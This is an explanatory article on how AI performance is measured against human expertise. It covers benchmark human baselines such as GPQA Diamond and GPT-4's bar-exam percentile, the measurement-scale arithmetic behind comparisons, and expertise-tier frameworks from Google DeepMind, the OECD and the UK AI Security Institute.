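# Measuring AI capability against human expertise and projecting its growth

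## The question and the basic ideas of measurement

Measuring artificial intelligence against human expertise means placing a machine's performance on a scale based on human performance. AI companies, researchers and governments use such scales to describe what current systems can do, and forecasters extend them to estimate when a system will match or pass a given group of people. The most familiar scale is schooling. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking with "a PhD-level expert" in any topic, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. He likened GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4 to a college student. By November 2026 he had switched from school levels to scientists, telling a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was now "mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists, according to The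 Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026).

Claims like these usually leave out some details of the comparison, such as which people and which tasks it covers. A "PhD-level expert" could mean a chemist answering questions about chemistry or about law, and the chemist would earn very different marks in each. Altman's phrase covers every topic. Demis Hassabis, who heads the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called that "nonsense", Futurism reported, but granted that the models had some PhD-level capabilities. Altman and Hassabis could accept the same test results and still disagree, because they generalise from them to different sets of tasks.

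High school, college and PhD come in a clear order, but the order doesn't show how far apart they are. A forecast also needs a date. In December 2026, Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, without giving a year or a test (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, 2026). Even a forecast with a year depends heavily on which tasks it covers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. The 69-year gap comes from the difference in definitions, though both estimates predate the advances of 2026.

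A checkable version of the PhD claim would be much narrower. For example, one could claim that a given model scores higher than the human expert average on GPQA, a test of PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts averaged about 70% and GPT-4 scored 39%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil*.

### Benchmarks, human baselines and the frontier

GPQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. Scoring is simple when each task has one correct answer. When a task has no single correct answer, as with an essay, a person or another AI system grades the work against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer contains. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods, along with a looser one that relies on users' preferences. Once the best systems answer nearly everything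 correctly, their scores are too close together to distinguish them. This is called saturation, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach it within two years of release.

A score of 70% on an unfamiliar test means little until the reader knows how people do on it. The human baseline is the measured score of a specified group of people on the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, proposes giving people and AI systems the same instructions, answer format and tools. If the AI can search the web and the people cannot, the gap between their scores reflects the difference in tools as well as any difference in ability.

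Published reports often omit the human baseline or the details needed to interpret it. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, and only 49 of them give a human baseline. Of those 49, only one states a time limit for participants and only one states the screen resolution. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they recruited them and how the human test differed from the AI's. Without these details, readers can't tell whether an average score of 70% came from five hurried volunteers or a hundred well-paid specialists.

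AI performance needs to be measured as carefully as human performance. When OpenAI presented its GPT-6 Astra model in October 2026 as the start of an era of general intelligence, independent researchers objected that its record scores relied on heavily tuned prompts, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly requires a frontier model to outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Under either definition, models lose frontier status as better ones appear, so a finding that "AI falls short of experts" applies to the AI available at the time and may be obsolete a year later.

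In November 2026 the leading public models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) places them level on one index of general capability and three points apart on another. That month Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026). In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve hard logic problems (Digital Journal, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

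### Rank among people, or what a system can do

A score can measure performance against other people or against the requirements of the task. A norm-referenced score is a rank within some group. A runner who finishes 500th out of 10,000 in a city marathon has beaten 95% of the field, but the same time would come last in an Olympic final. A driving test is criterion-referenced because the examiner checks whether the candidate can park, merge and stop safely, regardless of how many other candidates passed that day.

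People use "PhD level" both to rank models against people and to say that models meet a criterion. Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, was ranking them when he told an interviewer that they were "no longer just better than 90% of grad students", according to The Decoder. In *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow instead proposed a criterion, the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in the field. Evidence for Weil's statement does not show that a model meets Fortnow's criterion, because a model might outscore nearly every graduate student on exam questions and still fail to follow a new paper.

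One drawback of ranks is that they depend on the comparison group. Burnell and colleagues propose rating an AI system on each of ten mental faculties by the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system at the 99th percentile of that sample could still be ordinary among professors. Ranks also stop measuring progress once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, since its percentile would stay the same even if it improved tenfold.

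Criterion-referenced scales can extend past the best human, but they are hard to compare with one another. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of short-term memory, measured by how many two-digit numbers someone retains. That count shares no unit with a level of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They propose defining levels by what a task demands, then attaching to each level the share of the world's population that would succeed at it. They compare this to horsepower, a unit familiar enough that people could apply it to both a mill and a light bulb.

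### What the numbers on a scale permit

The arithmetic a scale allows depends on its type. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the usual classification in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only order, like finishing places in a race or Altman's sequence of high school student, college student and PhD-level expert. On an interval scale, equal steps are equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or time, also has a true zero, and "twice as much" makes sense only on a scale of this type.

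School marks are not a ratio scale, although they look like one. Suppose Anna gets 6 out of 10 and Ben gets 4, so Anna has 50% more marks. If the teacher adds ten easy questions that both pupils answer correctly, the scores become 16 and 14 out of 20, and Anna's lead shrinks to 14%. If the teacher instead removes four questions that both got right, the scores become 2 and 0 out of 6, and Anna's lead cannot be expressed as a percentage. Neither pupil's ability has changed. Zero marks does not mean zero knowledge, so the ratio between their marks depends on which questions the teacher chose.

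The steps between scores are not equal either. Ben might go from 4 to 6 with an afternoon's revision, but going from 8 to 10 could take him a year if the last two questions are much harder than the rest. Similarly, an AI model that moves from 35% to 70% on a benchmark has doubled its score, but it is not necessarily twice as capable.

### From ability and difficulty to a chance of success

Statisticians get around this by treating a score as the visible result of two hidden quantities, the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the question. The logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched letter S, turns the gap between them into a chance of success:

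P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Here a is ability, d is difficulty and e is a constant, about 2.718. If ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero, e^0 is 1, and the chance of success is 1/2, or 50%. If ability is two units above difficulty, e^−2 is about 0.135 and the chance is 1/1.135, or 88%. If ability is two units below it, e^2 is about 7.39 and the chance is 1/8.39, or 12%.

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Two extra units of ability raise a test-taker's chance of a correct answer from 50% to 88%, and two more raise it only to 98%. The formula depends only on the difference a − d, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. Differences in ability are therefore meaningful but the zero point is arbitrary, which makes this an interval scale.

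The correction changes how gains on GPQA compare. The step from GPT-4's 39% to the experts' 70% is 31 points, and the step from 70% to 88%, the top of the range that Romero and colleagues give for later models, is 18. If all the questions were equally hard, the logistic curve would convert these steps into 1.3 and 1.1 units of ability. But GPQA questions have four answer options, so a blind guesser gets about 25%, and allowing for that changes the figures to 1.9 and 1.3. The second step is therefore larger relative to the first than the percentage points suggest, but how much larger depends on the model of guessing.

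All this assumes that questions that are hard for people are also hard for machines, which may not be true. In support of the assumption, Romero and colleagues cite earlier experiments on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where human and AI errors were correlated and success fell along a logistic curve as difficulty rose. They note the same pattern when difficulty is measured by the time a person needs for the task. Difficulty can also be estimated from the answers to the questions, without relying on anyone's judgement. NIST, the US standards agency, did this by fitting a related family of statistical models to the results of 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks.

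### Logarithmic axes

Some quantities in AI forecasting, such as working time and computation, have a true zero and tend to grow by multiplication. Charts of them usually have a logarithmic axis, on which each gridline is a fixed multiple of the one before (10, 100, 1,000), rather than a fixed amount above it as on an ordinary axis (10, 20, 30).

Romero and colleagues cite a doubling time of seven months for the length of task an AI can complete. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows at this rate doubles five times in 35 months, reaching 32. On an ordinary axis the curve looks nearly flat at first and then rises steeply, because the last doubling, from 16 to 32, covers half the height of the chart. On a logarithmic axis every doubling covers the same height, and since each also takes seven months, the points fall on a straight line. A quantity that starts at y₀ and doubles every T months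 is y = y₀ × 2^(t/T) after t months. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T, a straight line with slope 1/T. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that bends upward means the doubling time is shrinking.

Logarithmic charts are easy to misread. The point halfway between the gridlines for 10 and 100 is about 32, not 55, and an error of half a gridline interval looks small but is about a factor of three. A percentage score cannot follow a rising straight line on such a chart for long, because a model at 25% can double its score only twice.

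Romero and colleagues also used a logarithmic scale for how rare it is for people to succeed at a task. A task at which one person in ten succeeds sits at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 3. They then checked an existing set of difficulty ratings in which each level up was supposed to cut the share of successful people tenfold. The share fell about seventeenfold per level for attention, about fivefold for knowledge, and hardly at all for comprehension. A level 4 rating therefore meant a different degree of rarity in attention than in knowledge. These factors are rough, because language models estimated the worldwide success rates from smaller samples. When the researchers tested the method on groups whose true results they knew, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a reasoning test and 12 to 16 on an international school test.

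## Which people the AI is compared with

The meaning of "human level" depends on the reference population, the people with whom an AI is compared. Even a narrow label such as "PhD-level experts" can cover groups with quite different scores. For example, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that collected human baselines from the literature, lists three for GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 questions from the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA. Specialists recruited for GPQA, who all had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field, scored 81.2%. PhD-level experts later recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. People with the same level of education in other fields scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing.

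### How the selection of questions widened the gap

The non-specialists did so badly partly because of how GPQA's creators chose the questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists correctly answered 65% of the full benchmark's 448 questions and non-specialists 34%, even though the non-specialists had more than 30 minutes of web access on average. For Diamond, the creators kept the questions that both specialists had answered correctly and most non-specialists had answered wrongly. The gap between the two groups grew from 31 points to 59.

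Many of the questions that pass such a filter do require specialist knowledge, but some pass by luck. Suppose three people guess blindly at every question, each with a 25% chance of being right, and the organisers discard every question that two or three of them guessed correctly. Half of the remaining questions have no correct guess and half have one out of three, so the guessers' score on them is one in six, or 17%, although their ability has not changed. Such a filter can push a group's score below chance, as happened with the real non-specialists, though tempting wrong options may also have contributed.

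The filter biases the specialists' score upward, because it removes questions that one of them answered incorrectly. If it had been applied strictly, they would have scored 100%, so some questions must have been included on weaker evidence. OpenAI's recruits took no part in the selection, so their 69.7% is free of this bias and is probably the better estimate of how a newly recruited specialist would do. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how closely each person's field matched the questions. Formal credentials are unlikely to explain the gap, since the higher-scoring group included people who had not yet finished their PhDs.

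In 2024, whether AI had overtaken specialists on GPQA Diamond depended on which of these two groups it was compared with. OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on the benchmark, though it cautioned that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". With one attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3%, which was above one group's 69.7% but below the other's 81.2%. Stanford's 2026 AI Index uses the higher baseline and shows models passing it before reaching 93% in 2025, according to R&D World.

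Today's models beat all three groups. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the best score, 96.3%, in *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a ranking by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Vals AI, another tester, has stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated (*GPQA Diamond*). GPT-6 Astra leads the experts by 31, 27 or 15 points, depending on the baseline, and published comparisons often mix the baselines up. Artificial Analysis prints the specialists' 65% from the full benchmark next to model scores on Diamond. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a public collection of ready-made tests, credits the 69.7% to GPQA's creators, although the figure is OpenAI's.

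### GPT-4's rank on the bar exam

When a test for people already exists, AI developers can rank a model against past candidates instead of recruiting people for comparison. The rank then depends on who those candidates were. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test for lawyers in much of the United States, and ranked at about the 90th percentile. The exam's administrators don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure.

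Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure matches a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. The February group is therefore weaker, with a median score of about 264, compared with 282 in July. Martínez then ranked the same GPT-4 score against other groups, and also ranked the multiple-choice and written halves separately.

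| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, mostly repeaters | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-timers' scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, took its mean from official data and inferred its spread from the pass rate in New York. Under that assumption, GPT-4 outscores 62 of every 100 first-timers. But 31 of the 100 score below 270, the most common pass mark, and don't qualify as lawyers with that score. Removing them leaves 69 people, and GPT-4 outscores 31 of them, or 45%. The paper's abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, which corresponds to a score of 300 in Martínez's conversion table.

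The written score is uncertain because the researchers who ran the simulated exam compared GPT-4's essays with examples of good answers, without the official marking guide or the training that bar examiners receive. They reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez told an audience of lawyers that the most accurate comparison was with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the aim was to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers (Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*). He is persuasive on that point, because "top 10% of test takers" suggests a typical field of candidates, and the February field was not typical. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the numbers are only of historical interest, but any percentile reported without a description of the comparison group has the same weakness.

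### How researchers obtain a human score

Bar candidates sit a real exam under standard conditions, but most human baselines come from people whom AI researchers recruited for the purpose, often as a small part of a larger project. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 such baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. According to Romero and colleagues, whose co-authors include Wei, the review found small samples, convenience samples, different test questions for people and for models, and no statement of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues concluded that existing baselines were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI, and they recommended a checklist for designing, running and reporting baselines.

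Some of the human baselines in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection come from very few people. On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the "skilled generalist" is one computer science PhD student, who scored 40%, and the "top performer" is one three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad, who scored 90%. Another test's baseline comes from three volunteers. With only one person per group, there is no way to tell how typical that person's score is of the group.

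Recruiting more people does not help if they lack the expertise they are described as having. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared language models with people at judging whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English scored 68.5%, and those who did not scored 69.0%, probably because the recruitment website did not make clear that "expertise" meant training in linguistics. Students recruited locally scored 80.8%. An AI that scored 75% would therefore outperform the self-described experts but not the students.

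Crowd workers may also score lower because they are less attentive. Pay can make them more attentive, and GPQA gave its non-specialists an incentive to do well. Researchers can also check attention with questions that anyone paying attention will get right. *HumanVQA* used eight of these and accepted participants who failed no more than two. Of 100 online participants, 84 passed all eight.

### Time, tools and answer format

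The same team, at the California Institute of Technology, measured how much test conditions alone can change human scores. They asked 153 people questions about images, drawn from a pool of 960. In the hardest condition, participants saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they wanted. Accuracy was 67% in the hardest condition and 81% in the easiest, and the gap reached 24 points on one of the ten benchmarks in the pool. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people in the hardest condition and six beat people in the easiest. Human accuracy also fell by 16 to 21 points when the researchers offered the original two to five answer options instead of only two.

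Tools can matter even more than time. On V*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, the published human score is 99%, but the Caltech participants reached only 61% in their best condition. The researchers suspect that some details were too small to see on a fixed-size screen, and they recommend that future studies let people zoom in or label the score as limited by the display. Access to information also affects the comparison. Bar candidates sit a closed-book exam, whereas GPT-4 was trained on a huge quantity of text and, as Martínez points out, effectively took an open-book exam. On GPQA, the non-specialists had the web and still scored 34%, so for those questions web access was a poor substitute for training in the field.

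### One person or a committee

Some human baselines combine the answers of several people, and a group usually scores higher than its typical member. If five people each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. Real people tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab labels such scores "committee". On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, crowd workers averaged 77%, while a panel reached 98% under a rule that counted a puzzle as solved if at least two participants had solved some of it. The human score of 95.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, is the majority vote of five crowd workers.

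The human baseline for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is 35%. It counts every problem that any team solved when about 40 people, a mix of outstanding undergraduates and subject experts, worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. The baseline is therefore at least as high as the best team's score and may be well above a typical team's. An AI that scored 30% would fall short of it but could still have outscored every team.

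Researchers can also take a vote among a model's answers to the same problem. On a 2024 mathematics exam for strong American high school students, OpenAI found that o1 averaged 74% with a single answer to each problem and 83% when it used the most common of 64 answers. One person's answer is best compared with a single model answer, and a committee's answer with one drawn from several model attempts.

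### Estimates in place of measurements

The best-known expert baseline in AI, a score of 89.8% on MMLU, is an estimate. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from chemistry to law. Some of the questions come from real exams, such as the US medical licensing exam, on which a candidate at the 95th percentile gets about 87%. For the expert score, the researchers used the 95th-percentile score where one existed and made what they call "an educated guess" for the other subjects. The only people they tested were crowd workers without special training, who got 34.5%.

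The "expert level" of 89.8% on MMLU is an estimate of how a hypothetical panel with a top-5% candidate in every subject would score. No actual expert or panel took the test and got that score. The estimate is a reasonable way to set a high target, but it is too imprecise to show whether a model with a similar score is above or below expert level. GPT-4o scored 88.0%, just below the estimate, and o1 scored 90.8%, just above it. An error of two points in the estimate could have put both models on the same side.

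Even when researchers have measured a baseline, the published figures for it can be inconsistent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the best models exceed its expert baseline by up to 60%. The report's text gives PhD holders' scores as approximately 40–50%, but the chart caption gives 38% for biology, which is outside that range, and 48% for chemistry. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* repeats the mismatch and applies the 40–50% range to biology specifically.

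The difference matters because "60% better" means a score of about 61% if the baseline is 38%, but 80% if it is 50%. The 38% is the safer figure, because the caption presents it as the baseline for the chart. The captions also describe the experts more broadly than the text does, as PhD holders "or equivalent professionals", such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background may know little about laboratory technique, which is one of the topics on the test. The biology models were ahead by a wide margin, so the main finding still holds, but "PhD-level" is a loose description of the people they beat.

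### Should researchers drop the comparison?

Some researchers see these problems as a reason to stop giving AI systems human tests. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists design and calibrate a test for a particular population, and its scores may mean something else for anyone outside it. A university entrance exam, for example, would reveal little about a six-year-old.

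A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Formally, F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), where X is the score, ξ the trait, g the group and F the distribution. Without invariance, equal scores may not reflect equal levels of the trait. For example, many personality tests reverse the wording of some questions, so a model that gives the same answer to everything scores near the middle of the scale. The human average is also near the middle, so a careless researcher could conclude that the model has a typical human personality.

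This is a strong objection to claims about traits such as intelligence or personality, but a weaker one to claims about tasks. GPT-6 Astra answers more GPQA questions correctly than chemists, physicists and biologists do, however it works internally. Burnell and colleagues' proposal for Google DeepMind likewise rates what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so. People assume that a chemist who does well on GPQA can also plan an experiment, because they know what chemists are like. The same score gives much weaker grounds for assuming this about an AI. The image study found a mismatch between models and people on a small scale, as each of its 20 models correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong even in the easiest condition.

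Sühr and colleagues grant that comparisons with people can offer valuable insights. Defenders of human baselines add that some questions require them. Romero and colleagues argue that nobody can tell when AI can automate a job without knowing how well people do it, and that policymakers and the public understand risks better in terms of what people can do. To address biased samples, they propose a better reference population, ideally that of the whole world. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows developers to omit a human comparison if they explain why it would be inappropriate or infeasible.

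A more practical argument is that AI has surpassed many of the old baselines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggests in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) setting tasks well above expert ability, such as mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve. On optimisation tasks, such as making a program run faster, a human result can still serve as a reference point without being the maximum score.

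Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, raise a different objection, arguing that contests between people and machines steer developers towards replacing workers. They argue that more tests should measure how well people do with an AI's help. They would keep tests of AI alone for basic screening and save trials with human participants for systems close to release. One study they cite found that training an AI only for its own accuracy can make the human–AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict when a complex model will be wrong.

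Tests of people working with AI would still require choosing the people carefully. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The benefit to a trained virologist could be quite different. Kulveit and colleagues describe a study of creative work in which non-experts who used a language model for feedback came closer to expert quality, while experts who let it write the first draft did worse because they stayed too close to that draft.

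## Levels of human expertise as a scale

After choosing a group of people to compare an AI with, researchers can divide human skill into named expertise tiers and report which tier the AI has reached. "Expert level" means more to most readers than "73% on a benchmark", but researchers have to decide where each tier begins and how much harder it is than the one below. They can define the boundaries by percentiles of a skilled group, descriptions written by experts, years of professional experience, or the share of all living people who would succeed at a task.

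### Percentiles of skilled adults

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. An "emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Skilled adults are those who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing would compare an AI only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

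Morris and colleagues rate generality separately from performance. A narrow system handles one task or a limited set, and a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 they classed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging. Without this separation, a chess program that beats every grandmaster could look closer to AGI than a chatbot that can discuss a wide range of topics.

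A general system earns the level it reaches on most tasks, so its rating depends on how people divide work into tasks. Suppose a system is superhuman at four tasks out of ten, expert at three and emerging at three. It is at least expert at seven out of ten, so it rates as expert. If someone splits one of the emerging tasks into six smaller ones, the system is at least expert at only seven out of 15, and its rating drops to emerging although its abilities haven't changed.

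The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, criticises the top level in particular. In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, it describes a standard such as "outperforms 100% of humans" as abstract and difficult to measure in practice. Measuring it would require an agreed list of tasks and a sample of skilled adults for each task. The ten faculties in Burnell and colleagues' 2026 proposal are a start on that list.

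The steps also differ in size. If ability among skilled adults follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the median, and the 99th is 2.33 above it. The step from competent to expert is therefore 1.28 standard deviations, and the step from expert to virtuoso is a similar 1.05. The size of the last step, from virtuoso to superhuman, depends on how many skilled people there are. In a group of a million, the best person would be about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, so the last step would be more than twice as large as the one before.

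### Levels described by experts

The OECD's framework has nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 represents problems AI solved long ago, and level 5 represents every aspect of the corresponding human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists wrote the levels, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024.

The experts matched levels with test results where they could. For vision, they sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600. Half performed at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The experts set the state of the art at level 3, the highest level at which they found robust performance. For manipulation (robots' handling of objects), they found 11 benchmark tasks, but no benchmark that covered levels 4 and 5 comprehensively. Social interaction had few usable tests, so the experts worked from examples of well-known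 systems, as the OECD explains in its notes on each scale.

The ratings in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* describe the best AI of November 2024.

| Scale | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o, at the lower edge of the level |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program; language models typically at level 2 |
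| Vision | 3 | The best specialised vision systems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planning and checking programs |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Large language models |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

Each rating goes to the best system of any type, so no single AI had this whole profile. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* put language models at only level 1 in problem solving because they were brittle and tended to state falsehoods as fact. That judgement is now out of date because it predates reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which the OECD left for its next edition, planned for early 2026.

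All nine ratings are 2 or 3, and the OECD acknowledges that this follows from how the experts built the scales. The experts put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what remained on the upper ones. A rating of 3 is therefore a poor measure of how far AI is from human ability. The scales should be better at measuring change, since later systems will be rated against the same descriptions.

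Comparing one scale with another is harder still, because level 5 represents a different degree of human ability on each. Level 5 in creativity requires work on a par with world-class creators, and the general population is at level 4. Level 5 in vision requires only ordinary eyesight. One level 5 task in metacognition is to find a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse "or similar" and email it to a colleague, which most office workers could manage. The experts also placed the same weakness at different levels, expecting AI to evaluate its own knowledge critically at level 3 of the metacognition scale, but to think critically about language only at level 5 of the language scale. The OECD lists inconsistent human baselines among the limitations it wants to fix.

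These inconsistencies matter when the levels are used in calculations. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, compares AI's levels with those each occupation requires and combines the differences into a single gap index. It finds the smallest gaps in routine information processing and administrative work, and the largest in jobs that depend on judgement in context and on understanding people. Anyone building such an index has to assume how much a step in language counts relative to a step in manipulation, and the level descriptions give no basis for that choice.

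### Years of experience in cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its cybersecurity tasks into four tiers by the skill and experience a person would need to complete them. When it reported a set of tests in 2026, AISI described the lowest tier as suited to a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security. Apprentice-level tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years.

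In late 2023, the best models succeeded at apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. Two years later their average was 50%, and AISI had tested the first model able to complete any expert-level task. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), also from AISI, no model could do so before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. (AISI also tracks the working time of the tasks that models complete, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that it cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to 4.7.)

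Models thus went from failing at most beginners' tasks to succeeding at most experts' tasks in about two and a half years, whereas a person needs ten years or more to make the same progress. Years of experience reflect how long people take to acquire a skill alongside their other work, and AI may acquire skills in a different order, so this comparison does not show that AI learns four times as fast. The tiers also rest on a judgement of how much experience a person would need, not on a human baseline, which would require people with one, five and ten years of experience to attempt the same tasks.

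A tier applies to a single task, but a real attack requires many tasks in sequence. In its 2025 tests, AISI built a small network in which an attacker had to pass nine stages. It published results for the first three, tested separately, and models increasingly passed the easiest but seldom the other two. By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, but did so in only three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Small failure rates compound over a long sequence. If each of 32 steps had an independent 96% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed 27% of the time.

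The success rates also depend on how much computing the evaluator uses. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular report higher success rates when models may generate more text per task. AISI had earlier raised one model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points just by improving its instructions and tools. A model can therefore move up a tier partly because of better or more expensive testing.

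### Difficulty as rarity

Romero and colleagues define the difficulty of a task by the share of the world's population that would succeed at it:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is that share, L is the level, and B is the factor by which the share shrinks from one level to the next. If everyone succeeds, p is 1 and L is 0. A level defined this way refers to the same population for every skill, unlike "level 3" on an OECD scale.

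Few tests report success rates for all the skills of interest, so the researchers start from a system that rates questions by their content, ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2025. A language model uses a written rubric to rate how much a question demands on each of 18 dimensions, from 0 to 5 or more. The dimensions include logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, attention, and knowledge of five broad fields. For most fields of knowledge, level 1 corresponds to primary school, level 3 to high school, level 4 to undergraduate study, and level 5 to graduate study or beyond. The volume dimension depends on the logarithm of the time a competent person would need.

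These ratings describe the question and don't depend on who answers it. ADeLe's rule of thumb was that the ability to answer questions at each successive level was ten times rarer among people. Romero and colleagues tested this with results from the international school studies PISA (2009) and TIMSS (2003 and 2011), two reasoning tests, and a set of 401 questions answered by 189 people in the US and UK. They estimated the worldwide success rate for each question and compared it with the ADeLe rating.

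A question can be hard for several reasons at once. To separate them, the researchers counted a question towards a dimension only if no other dimension had a higher rating. A geometry problem worded in difficult vocabulary would count towards vocabulary if that were its main obstacle. For each dimension, they then averaged the estimated difficulty of the questions at each ADeLe level and drew a straight line through the averages. The slope m of that line gives the base, B = 10^m. The base is about 5.1 for knowledge (m = 0.71), 17 for attention (m = 1.24) and 32 for volume (m = 1.5).

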